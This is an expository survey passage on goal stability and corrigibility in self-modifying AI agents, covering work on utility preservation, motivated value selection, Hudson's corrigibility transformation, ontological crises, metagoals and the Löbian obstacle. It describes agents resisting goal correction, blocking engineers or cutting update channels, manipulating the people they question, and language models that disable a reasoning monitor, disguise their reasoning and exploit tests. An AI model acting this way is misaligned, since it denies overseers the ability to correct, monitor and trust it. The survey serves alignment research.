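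Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an agent would change its utility function. The agent expects the change to serve its old utility function better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe the function. An agent far more powerful than everyone else does not meet the second condition, so it keeps its goal. Among many closely matched rivals, they expect each agent to replace nearly all of its original goal with one suited to survival. They argue for this with a fictional story and informal game theory, so this outcome is a possibility rather than a forecast. Trust is also harder to gain than the examples suggest, because an agent that can rewrite its goal to please others can rewrite it again later. In their story, the changed agent searches its own code for a hidden mechanism that its former self may have planted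 to change it back.

The remaining assumption, correct foresight, is probably the hardest for a real system to meet. In the 2016 model, the agent knows exactly which of its actions modify it and what each modification does. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that common learning methods don't meet this assumption. A model-free agent learns from experience which actions lead to reward and never evaluates a predicted future, so it doesn't apply its current utility function to one. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will then take the best actions, even if it won't, so it doesn't predict how a self-modification would change the agent's later policy. The argument also fails if the reward function itself favors a self-modification, which is more likely when the agent has learned that function from data.

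The agent must also choose perfectly. Without that condition, the loss can grow exponentially, according to *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020). Even perfect choice and foresight won't preserve a goal whose terms lose their meaning as the agent learns more about the world.

### The cost of keeping a goal

Where the assumptions do hold, an agent's tendency to keep its goals makes it harder for its builders to correct them. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports simulations of an agent that makes cars in a toy universe and can change its own reward function at the third time step. The agent never makes the change if its successor would no longer act optimally by the original function, and it is indifferent if the successor would make just as many cars. If a physical process would corrupt the function unless the agent intervened,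 the agent has an incentive to block that process. A realistic agent would have the same incentive to block an engineer who came to correct a mistake in its goal.

Such corrections are likely to be necessary. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) lists three reasons: the developers may have specified the wrong goal, the agent may have learned the right goal wrongly, or people may want something different later. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the word "corrigible" to describe an agent that accepts such changes.

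Everitt and colleagues note two more problems. Designers may want the agent's utility function to change as it learns what people value. If the agent judges the future by its initial utility function, it has reason to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. Designers may also make an agent occasionally try unpromising actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. Trying them usually lowers its expected utility, so the agent may modify itself to stop.

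### Motivated value selection

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) examines the conflict between learning values and acting on them. An agent that learns its values by asking people questions can often predict the answers, so it can use its present values to decide what to ask, whom to ask and how to phrase the question. It might question people when they are tired, ask leading questions, or in the extreme case take over the channel and supply the answers itself. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. Hibbard treats it as one case of a wider problem, in which an agent's utility function becomes inconsistent with its own definition.

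The title of Armstrong's example, "Cake or Death", comes from a comedy sketch. An agent assigns a probability of one half to the view that baking cakes is good and one half to the view that killing people is good. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask which view is correct, and it will believe the answer.

First suppose that the agent judges everything by its present, divided values. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5, or cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average, so the agent doesn't ask. Like the realistic agent, this learner looks ahead to a self with other values and prefers not to become that self.

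Armstrong's correction is to score each possible future by the values that would be correct in that future:

choose a to maximise Σ P(w | e, a) × Σ u(w) P(C(u) | w)

Here a is an action, e is the evidence so far, w is a possible world, and C(u) is the statement that u is the correct utility function. The outer sum runs over worlds and the inner one over utility functions. With this formula, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 and not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent asks.

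The formula creates a new problem if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it already knows that people will say "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent avoids asking. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3, and the agent would scheme to be told "cake". Because it uses its future values, it has some of the hedonistic agent's preference for values that are easy to satisfy.

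To remove that preference, Armstrong adds a condition on how the agent's probabilities may move:

E[ P(C(u) | a) ] = P(C(u)) for every utility function u and every action a

He calls this condition conservation of expected ethics. An answer may change the agent's opinion greatly, but the agent must not be able to predict the direction of the change. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" should therefore value cake already. The condition resembles a rule for ordinary beliefs: someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them should be convinced today.

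Even this condition isn't enough. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be the easy option, the one it can produce three of, but expects to hear that "the moral option is the hard one". Its average opinion of cake stays at one half, so it satisfies the condition, but asking lowers its expected utility from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on any fact h, such as "cake is easy". He admits that he doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this stronger condition, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

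He does offer a cruder design that avoids the problem by compensation. The agent maximises a utility function u until it receives a signal to switch to v. At that moment its score becomes

v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the signal fails)

plus a constant. The signal passes through a random device with a minute chance of blocking it for good, which gives the last term a meaning. Suppose the agent would expect 100 paperclips if the signal failed, and expects to make 40 staples after switching from paperclips to staples. After the switch, its score is the number of staples minus 40 plus 100, so it expects 100 either way. If it arranges beforehand to make 60 staples instead, the amount subtracted rises to 60 and it gains nothing. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely for u before the switch and purely for v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

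An agent that doesn't care about the switch also has no reason to look after it. It might take the signalling equipment apart for raw materials, or build other agents that cannot receive the signal. It will also give up any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson proposes a way to construct a corrigible version of almost any goal. Authorised people send updates to the agent through designated channels. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even with a guarantee that the goal would survive every update sent through those channels. An agent with such a goal therefore spends no effort on avoiding those updates.

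The construction has three parts:

- Every action comes in two versions, one that refuses any update arriving during the action and one that accepts it. Refusing costs nothing.
- The agent becomes myopic, which means that it cares only about the reward for its current action.
- That reward is the long-run value that the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates, whether or not it does refuse them. Accepting earns a small bonus, δ.

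In symbols, the new reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts updates

where Q is the expected long-run value under the original goal.

Suppose the paperclip maker expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps working and refuses updates, but only 40 if it accepts them, because an update is probably on its way. It could also cut the wire that carries updates, but that takes time, so it would expect to make 95. With δ = 1, the values are as follows.

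| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work, refuse updates | 100 | 100 |
| Work, accept updates | 40 | 101 |
| Cut the wire, refuse updates | 95 | 95 |
| Cut the wire, accept updates | 95 | 96 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by refusing updates, whereas under the transformed goal it does best by working and accepting them, even though the likely result is 40 paperclips. Each part of the construction is necessary. Myopia alone would achieve nothing, because an agent whose reward equalled the original long-run value would still resist updates. Letting the agent refuse freely makes cutting the wire a waste of time, so refusal is the only method of avoiding updates that is worth using. The new reward then removes the advantage of refusing.

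Hudson proves that the transformation yields a corrigible goal whenever the original goal is "basic", meaning that it places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. Up to the first request for an update, the agent also does as well by the original goal as it would have without the transformation. This second result requires that an action have the same consequences whatever the agent's goal. That requirement fails when people treat an agent differently because of its goal, as does the assumption of Everitt and colleagues. Hudson expects such treatment to help corrigible agents, since people will probably cooperate with them more readily.

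The agent avoids the hedonistic temptation because it receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so rewriting its goal comes too late to raise the reward. Such an agent has no incentive to tamper with its own goal or to stop authorised people from changing it. However, its reward can depend only on the situation and the action chosen, not on what happens next. Hudson shows that, when the agent has a rich enough set of actions, no goal that rewards outcomes can remove the incentive to tamper in every case where the agent has learned the goal slightly wrong.

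A corrigible agent might still build an incorrigible successor. Hudson extends the transformation by letting the agent refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates and by penalising the creation of incorrigible ones. The proof depends on a known list of the actions that create such agents. Nobody has that list, though Hudson suggests that training a neural network on an incorrigible goal could stand in for it for now.

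The experiments are small. In one grid world, an agent had to cross a tile that sometimes sent a shutdown signal, which it could disable by pressing a button. It was supposed to disable an unauthorised signal but not the authorised one. Agents trained with the transformation usually did this, while agents trained by the other methods almost never did. In a second grid world, where an update taught a fruit-picking agent to leave unripe fruit, simply giving the agent a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation.

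Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When the instructions mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1.0% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated in about nine cases out of ten, as intended, because the transformation preserves the original goal. But the models were following a description of a goal in a prompt, and Hudson hasn't yet tested whether a language model trained on the transformed reward would behave the same way.

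Some dangers remain even if training works. An agent can do serious harm before anyone asks it to stop, and it can disable an update channel as a side effect of other actions. If blocking updates has no downside for the agent, the transformed goal gives it no strict reason to avoid doing so, so the designers have to make disrupting the channel at least slightly worse for the agent than leaving it alone. A corrigible agent also accepts bad updates as readily as good ones. Hudson warns that whoever controls the designated channel could switch an agent from a broadly beneficial goal to one that serves private interests.

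## Repeated revision of goals and concepts, from 2011

An agent can lose its goal even if its utility function doesn't change. A utility function ranks outcomes in the terms of some ontology, which is the set of objects and states the agent uses to describe the world. If the agent learns that the world consists of something else, the function may no longer apply to anything. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In its example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers specified in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum description of the world, in which atoms are not clear-cut objects and may not appear at all. It can't plan until it works out what its goal means in the new description.

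A goal stated purely in terms of percepts avoids the crisis, because the possible sequences of percepts stay the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, has such a goal, since it maximises the values it receives through its reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory, partly because such an agent may tamper with its reward, as Omohundro had warned. He looked instead for a systematic way to translate a goal from one ontology to another.

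### Translating a goal

His method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. The old utility function U gives a number to every state of the old model. The method finds a map φ from new states to old ones and gives each new state s the utility

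U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) U(r)

where φ(r | s) is the probability that s corresponds to the old state r, and the sum runs over all old states. The utility of a new state is therefore a weighted average of old utilities.

To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. The two maps should let each model stand in for the other. Suppose the agent starts from a state in the new model, translates it into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings. For every action x, the conditions are

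ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣψ ≈ T₀ˣ

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀

Here T is the table of transition probabilities, A is the table of sensor probabilities, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. A computer searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total error. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utilities for the four cells are (0, 0, 0, 1). It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the search was, in rounded form:

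| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The translated utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent still heads for the right end, as most people would expect. If the old utilities had been (0, 10, 20, 0), the new ones would be about (0, 10, 15, 20, 0). The middle cell gets a compromise value of 15 because it is half like a cell worth 10 and half like one worth 20. The method compares only the structure of the two models, so the result doesn't depend on what the designers would have wanted for a cell they didn't know existed.

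The search also found several local optima, meaning pairs of maps that no small change would improve. An agent's resulting goal could depend on which of these it stopped at. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and warned that it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

### Translating more than once

An agent that keeps learning may change its ontology many times, and small losses in translation can add up. If the agent uses the corridor maps to translate a goal into the five-cell model and back, old cell 2 returns as itself with a probability of about 0.85 and as cell 3 with about 0.13. A goal that gave cell 2 a utility of 10 and every other cell 0 comes back with about 8.5 for cell 2 and 1.4 for cell 3. After ten round trips, the two utilities are about 4.7 and 4.5, so the agent is almost indifferent between the two cells.

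The goal of standing at the right end survives the round trip between the two models unchanged. The agent's sensors detect the right end, so that cell in one model maps to the same cell in the other, whereas cells 2 and 3 look the same to the agent. De Blanc describes the round trip as close to lossless in both directions. That overstates the accuracy of a trip that starts in the five-cell model, since the middle cell maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.28.

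The losses don't accumulate if every translation starts from the original goal. De Blanc suggests a similar approach for practical use, in which programmers write the utility function for one ontology they understand and a program translates it into all the others before the agent starts running. But this works only for ontologies the programmers can specify in advance, for example as members of one mathematical family.

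Some concepts should survive a change of ontology better than others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a condition under which a concept is certain to carry over. They consider an old model and a new one that give the same probabilities for a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but use different hidden variables. In both models, the observations are independent once the hidden variable's value is known. The old hidden variable is certain to be a function of the new one, whatever the new one is, if and only if the old variable can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

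Temperature is their standard example. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two separate chunks of gas in equilibrium, the temperature can be determined from either chunk, and the chunks have nothing else in common. Any new variable that explains what the chunks share must therefore contain the temperature. The condition is also necessary. The new model might use either X₁ or X₂ as its hidden variable, so a concept that is preserved in both cases must be recoverable from either observation.

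The theorem helps the agent that had to control a temperature, but it assumes that the old and new models make the same predictions about the observations in question. Agents often change their ontology because the new one makes different predictions. For example, the two corridor models give different numbers of steps for walking from one end to the other. Wentworth and Lorell require the predictions to match only on some observations, and they allow the conditions on the hidden variables to hold approximately, but many sets of observations have no hidden variable that meets those conditions even approximately.

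### When revision settles

Repeated revision can also fail to settle, even when the revision rule never changes. One example comes from the revision theory of truth, in which each revision turns one hypothesis about which sentences are true into the next. Under this process, the liar sentence alternates between true and not true forever. Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta developed the theory independently and first published it in 1982, and Gupta and Nuel Belnap gave the standard account in a 1993 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory is meant to model paradoxical reasoning rather than block it.

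Gupta and Belnap call a sentence stably true in a sequence of revisions if it is true from some stage onwards, and categorically true if it is stably true in every sequence, whatever the starting hypothesis. The truth-teller keeps whichever value it starts with, so it is stable in every sequence but neither categorically true nor categorically false. The liar is not stable in any sequence.

The distinction is also useful for agents. A rule such as "value whatever you value now" would behave like the truth-teller. If engineers saw that an agent's goal had stopped changing, they would know only that it was stable in that run. They would have to start the agent with other goals to find out whether it always ended up with the same one.

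Even if every part of a system eventually settles, the whole system may never settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with an endless list of sentences. The first is a logical truth, the second asserts that the first is true, the third asserts that the second is true, and so on. A further sentence, B, asserts that everything on the list is true. If we start by assuming that none of these sentences is true, each revision makes one more sentence on the list true. Every sentence on the list eventually settles, but B remains false at every finite stage. Gupta and Belnap therefore continue the revisions through infinite stages, where B becomes true and stays true, but a physical agent can't complete infinitely many revisions.

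If an agent has a finite number n of sentences to revise, there are 2ⁿ possible hypotheses, so a fixed revision rule must return to an earlier hypothesis within 2ⁿ revisions. After that, the agent either stays at a fixed point or repeats a cycle.

Adding more truth values can create a fixed point that revision still doesn't reach. Saul Kripke's rival theory of truth allows a sentence to be neither true nor false. If we represent middle values by letting truth be a number v from 0 to 1, the liar's rule becomes v → 1 − v, which has a fixed point at 0.5. But a sentence that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 and never reaches 0.5.

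### Goal change as a contraction

A stronger condition ensures that revision approaches a fixed point. A revision rule f is a contraction if it brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. In symbols, there is a number c below 1 such that

d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y)

for all x and y, where d measures distance. By a standard theorem, a contraction on a space without gaps has exactly one fixed point, and repeated revision approaches it from anywhere.

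Suppose an agent's goal is a single number g, such as the weight it gives to speed over accuracy. If each revision applies the rule g → 0.5g + 3, an agent that starts at 0 moves to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6, the rule's fixed point (the value it leaves unchanged). An agent that starts at 20 moves to 13, 9.5, 7.75 and also approaches 6. The rule g → 1.2g − 1.2 has the same fixed point, but each revision increases the distance from it by a fifth. An agent that starts at exactly 6 stays there, but one that starts at 6.1 reaches about 9.8 after 20 revisions.

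A contraction makes a goal settle, but it doesn't preserve the goal the agent started with. The agents that began at 0 and 20 both end up with a weight of 6, so their designers' choice of starting goal made no difference in the long run.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes to build a condition of this kind into the agent's own motivation. He doubts that designers can protect a goal by making part of the software unchangeable. The adaptable parts may find ways around the fixed part, and the agent may persuade or bribe someone to change it. His agent therefore spends some of its effort on a metagoal, a goal about how its goals should change. The metagoal asks it to make every change of goal smaller than the last by a factor c:

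d(Gₙ₊₁, Gₙ) ≤ c · d(Gₙ, Gₙ₋₁)

Here Gₙ is the goal after n revisions. (Goertzel writes < rather than ≤, but ≤ also lets the agent stop changing altogether.)

If the first change has size δ, all the changes together add up to at most

δ + cδ + c²δ + … = δ/(1 − c)

The goal ends up within 2δ of where it began if c = 0.5, but could move as far as 100δ if c = 0.99. So this condition protects the original goal if the first change is small and c isn't too close to 1.

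Goertzel goes further and argues that the metagoal makes the agent's whole development a contraction on average, which would lead to a single equilibrium. This doesn't follow from shrinking steps alone. Suppose two agents have goals at 0 and 100, and both move up by 1, then ½, then ¼ and so on. Both obey the metagoal with c = 0.5, but they settle at 2 and 102, as far apart as they started. For anyone who wants the agents to keep their goals, this is better than a true contraction, which would give both the same goal. Goertzel describes his argument as heuristic and lists multiple equilibria among seven ways it could fail.

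Another of the seven is random disturbance. If each revision under g → 0.5g + 3 also adds a random push with a standard deviation of 1, g never settles but keeps varying around 6, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Goertzel expects real systems to behave like this, with small fluctuations that the metagoal keeps within bounds. The inequality then often fails for individual revisions, so it describes only a tendency.

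The measure of distance may be harder to get right. A measure that counted changed letters would treat "protect patients" and "protect patents" as nearly the same goal. Goertzel warns that an agent can look stable by the chosen measure while drifting in ways the measure doesn't capture. He also considers an agent that can revise the measure, and requires each new measure to be close to the old one, as judged by the old one. Each revision then has what Koch calls local evaluative closure, but that doesn't ensure that the series of revisions settles. To argue that it does, Goertzel imagines a "super-metric", a fixed measure that the agent never uses. His argument requires that changes which shrink by the agent's shifting measures also shrink by the fixed one, which he suggests is plausible but doesn't prove.

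Goertzel also describes a looser aim, moderated goal evolution, in which goals keep changing but not too fast. This doesn't limit the total change, since a goal that moves by 0.1 in the same direction at every revision has moved by 100 after 1,000 revisions. Goertzel accepts this because he wants agents to be able to outgrow their early goals. One version relies on Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point for any continuous rule on a suitably bounded space. The rule v → 1 − v meets those conditions, but repeating it from any start other than 1/2 never reaches the fixed point. Because repetition may not be enough, the agent has to search for modifications that lead to a stable pattern, for instance by simulating many altered versions of itself, which takes far more computing power than step-by-step revision.

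### Perrier's operators

To measure how far a goal has moved, someone has to be able to tell the old goal from the new one. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, asks what happens when self-modification reaches the distinctions on which such comparisons rely. He represents the states of a system as vectors. If an agent has two possible versions, the first is (1, 0), the second is (0, 1), and other vectors are weighted combinations of the two. Three operators, which for a finite number of states are matrices, act on these vectors:

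- the update operator U takes a state to the next one;
- the difference operator D marks each distinguishable part of the system with its own label;
- the self-representation operator R builds a description of the system from those labels, so that R = F(D) for some formula F.

Two operators U and D commute if the order in which they act makes no difference, so that their commutator, [U, D] = UD − DU, is zero. Perrier calls anything that commutes with U a supplement for U. He takes the word from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who used it for something outside an operation that the operation still depends on. Perrier requires a supplement because, he argues, a modification has to leave something in place, since otherwise there is no definite object that it has modified.

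A criterion of identity is a projector Π, an operator that keeps one component of a vector and discards the rest. The trivial projectors, which keep everything or nothing, don't count. If some nontrivial projector commutes with U, D and R, the system has what Perrier calls unconditional identity. Otherwise its identity is "supplemental", meaning it holds only relative to a choice of which operators to treat as fixed.

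His propagation theorem concerns self-descriptions that F builds by adding and multiplying D and operators that commute with U. For these,

[U, R] = Σ Aⱼ [U, D] Bⱼ

where the operators Aⱼ and Bⱼ depend on F. The proof applies a product rule, [U, YZ] = [U, Y]Z + Y[U, Z], until every term contains [U, D]. So an update that fails to commute with the labels also fails to commute with the self-description, unless the terms on the right cancel or vanish.

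### Swapping two states

The smallest interesting case has two states and an update that swaps them. With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix,

U = (0 1; 1 0) and D = (1 0; 0 2)

The labels are 1 and 2. Multiplying in both orders gives

UD = (0 2; 1 0) and DU = (0 1; 2 0)

so [U, D] = (0 1; −1 0), which isn't zero. If the system starts in state 1 and the update comes first, the result is state 2 with label 2. If the labelling comes first, the result is state 2 with the old label, 1.

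The theorem can be checked with the self-description R = D². The product rule gives [U, D²] = D[U, D] + [U, D]D, which equals 3[U, D], so D² also fails to commute with U. With R = D² − 3D, the terms cancel and [U, R] = 0. The swap leaves this R unchanged because it no longer distinguishes the two states, giving state 1 the value 1 − 3 = −2 and state 2 the value 4 − 6 = −2.

The swap does preserve one non-trivial component, the symmetric combination, in which both states have equal weight. The projector onto it is

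Π = ½(1 1; 1 1)

and UΠ = ΠU = Π. But Π doesn't commute with D. The only non-trivial projectors that do are the two that pick out a single state, and neither of those commutes with the swap. By Perrier's definition, this system has only supplemental identity.

### What the algebra proves about identity

The theorem's implications for identity depend on how one chooses to represent the system. For the same swap, one can choose a different difference operator, D′, which gives label 1 to the symmetric combination and label 2 to the antisymmetric one, in which the states have opposite weights. D′ commutes with both U and Π. If the self-description is D′ itself, the system now has unconditional identity, although the update hasn't changed.

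What the vectors represent also matters. If an agent is always in exactly one of two versions, the symmetric combination could represent an observer who thinks each version is equally likely to be running, but it isn't itself a version of the agent. The observer still thinks so after the swap, but that doesn't mean either version has persisted. Any reshuffling of two or more states leaves their equal mixture unchanged, so a preserved projector can be easy to find and have little to do with identity. Perrier notes that vectors are only one way to represent self-modifying systems.

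A non-zero commutator shows only that the system has moved from a state with one label to a state with another, which is true of many ordinary changes. It does not show that the system has changed how it makes distinctions. In the swap, D is the same matrix before and after. This limits what can be concluded from membership in Perrier's class A, the strongly self-modifying systems in which the update fails to commute with the projector for every labelled part. A light switch that goes from on to off and back meets the formal conditions for class A if its self-description is simply its label.

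Class A requires a single update that disturbs every part of a system. Perrier argues that superintelligence belongs in this class because a maximally adaptive system must be able to change every part of itself, but an agent could do that by revising its parts in turn while the rest stayed fixed. Perrier says that existing programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine fall short of class A because some structure always stays outside the update.

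He also calls class A "the liar writ large", but this is an analogy, not a consequence of the theorem. In his treatment of the liar, the relevant commutator is zero, and the contradiction comes from the additional assumption that every sentence is either true or false. Class A has a nonzero commutator, which leads to a mismatch between an old self-description and a new one. In the swap, the old description is only out of date, and the system can correct it by describing itself again.

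Perrier's requirement that something stay distinguishable is more persuasive than his conclusion about superintelligence. Compare the swap with an update that sends both states to state 1:

M = (1 1; 0 0)

M doesn't commute with D either, and unlike the swap, it is irreversible. Anyone who knows the swap rule can work out the earlier state from the later one, but after the merger, the state alone isn't enough to determine where the system started. The search for a preserved projector doesn't detect this loss of information, because M is itself a non-trivial projector and commutes with itself.

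A revision can be traced from its result only if different earlier states lead to different later states, or if something keeps a record of the earlier state. Whether two versions also behave differently is a separate question that takes trials to answer. A merger that writes the old state to a log is traceable as long as later updates don't change the log. Perrier observes that people keep such records of ordinary software in source control and institutional files, outside the program itself. An agent with permission to edit those records could erase the evidence of its earlier states.

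## Why an agent cannot simply prove its successor sound, from 2013

A record of past revisions shows what an agent changed, but the agent also needs to know beforehand whether a change is safe. The Gödel machine relies on proof for this. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked whether an agent that relies on proof can approve a successor that works in the same way. They wanted agents that tile, meaning that each successor could approve another like itself, without end. The most straightforward design can't approve even the first successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle because it follows from a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

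### What the parent has to prove

The first agent, called the parent, uses a proof system T, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for arithmetic. It takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe, where "safe" stands for any condition its designers can state formally. One of its possible actions is to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T.

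An agent usually builds a successor to think better than it does. If the successor could only ever take two actions, the agent could prove each of them safe in advance, but it would then have done the successor's thinking for it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper introduces this point as the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so the agent building one has to reason about it in more abstract terms. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection and argued that formal models of it should respect the principle.

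People already reason this way about chess programs. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers decided to run it against Garry Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make. They knew how it searched through possible continuations, which justified believing that it would try to win and would be good at it.

The usual mathematics of choice doesn't capture how a parent agent can reason about a successor whose actions it can't foresee. Backward induction, for example, starts from the last decision and works back, so an agent needs a plan for every later situation before it can make its first choice. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares turned to formal proof because expected utility maximisation doesn't capture this kind of reasoning. A proof can cover actions the parent can't foresee by using statements that begin "for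 every action a".

By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove:

1. For every action a, if the successor takes a, then T proves that a is safe.

To approve the successor, it needs to prove:

2. For every action a, if the successor takes a, then a is safe.

The step that would lead from 1 to 2 is:

3. For every action a, if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true, so statement 3 is the claim that T is sound on questions of safety. The designers presumably believe this claim, or they would have given the parent a different system. But the parent acts only on what T proves, so T itself has to prove statement 3.

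Fallenstein and Soares found the same gap in 2014 in an agent that takes a default action unless it has a proof that another is at least as good. Its designers can justify this rule by pointing out that the agent takes either the default or an action that T has proved to be no worse. To justify a successor with the same design in this way, the agent would have to assume that what T proves is true.

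### Löb's theorem

Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem states that if T can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then T can already prove P. In symbols, with ⊢ marking what T proves,

if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P

The proof uses a sentence L that asserts "if this sentence is provable, then P". Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves guarantees that T contains one. T can then prove each of these lines in turn:

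| Line | Why T can prove it |
|---|---|
| 1. □P → P | The assumption |
| 2. L ↔ (□L → P) | The definition of L |
| 3. □L → □(□L → P) | Any proof of L yields a proof of what L asserts |
| 4. □L → □□L | If L has a proof, T can check it and so prove that L is provable |
| 5. □L → □P | By 3 and 4, T would have proofs of both □L → P and □L, which together yield P |
| 6. □L → P | From 5 and 1 |
| 7. L | From 6, since this is what L asserts |
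| 8. □L | T has just proved L and can check the proof |
| 9. P | From 6 and 8 |

The Löbian obstacle follows from Löb's theorem. If T proves its own soundness for every sentence P, so that T ⊢ □P → P, then the theorem implies that T also proves every P. This includes "0 = 1" and "it is safe to delete all the safeguards", so a proof in T is no evidence that a sentence is true.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that proving one instance of □P → P is enough to make T inconsistent. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that T does not prove 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

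Trusting T only on questions of safety, which is all statement 3 requires, would not help the parent, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately. For any action a, if T proves "if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe", then T proves that a is safe. A parent with statement 3 would therefore prove every action safe. In the 2014 model, T would prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make that default the worst possible policy.

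Statement 3 may well be true, and people outside the system may have good reason to believe it. But the parent can't establish it by the only method it accepts, so it rejects successors that are obviously safe.

### The procrastination paradox

Giving an agent more trust in its successors can be worse than giving it too little. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an agent whose goal is for somebody to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it is in the same position at the next step.

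The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox.

The argument requires only that the agent trust its later self's reasoning enough, which it does if it reasons in a system that asserts its own soundness. If the agent instead uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it can't prove that its later self's conclusions are true, so it has no proof that waiting works and presses the button now. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as the means by which ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox. Any method that removes the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

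### Successors with weaker systems

The simplest workaround gives each successor a weaker proof system than its parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every sentence P, the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P". Let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁, and so on. No system in this tower has such axioms about itself, so the tower avoids the inconsistency that would otherwise follow from Löb's theorem.

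A chain of three agents would work as follows:

- The first agent uses T₂ and wants to build a second that uses T₁. It can see from the code that the second will act only on proofs in T₁, and T₂ has an axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true. It can therefore prove the second agent safe, and it builds it.
- The second agent uses its axioms about T₀ to approve a third agent that uses T₀. The first agent's proof already covered this decision, because building the third agent is one of the second agent's actions.
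- The third agent uses plain ZFC. It can still act on ordinary proofs of safety, but it has no axiom that would let it approve a fourth agent in the same way.

By this argument, an agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times and then has to stop. Each rewrite also leaves it able to prove less. Suppose a machine searches for a contradiction in ZFC and will explode if it finds one. The second agent can prove that it is safe to leave the machine running, because T₁ proves that ZFC is consistent. The third agent can't prove this (unless ZFC is inconsistent), even though it may be the fastest and best-informed of the three.

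### Chains that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave a construction with an endless chain of successors, known as Marcello's waterfall after Herreshoff's first name. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a review written after a MIRI workshop, reports that this construction is subject to the procrastination paradox. Each agent is willing to put off the goal because it believes the next one will achieve it.

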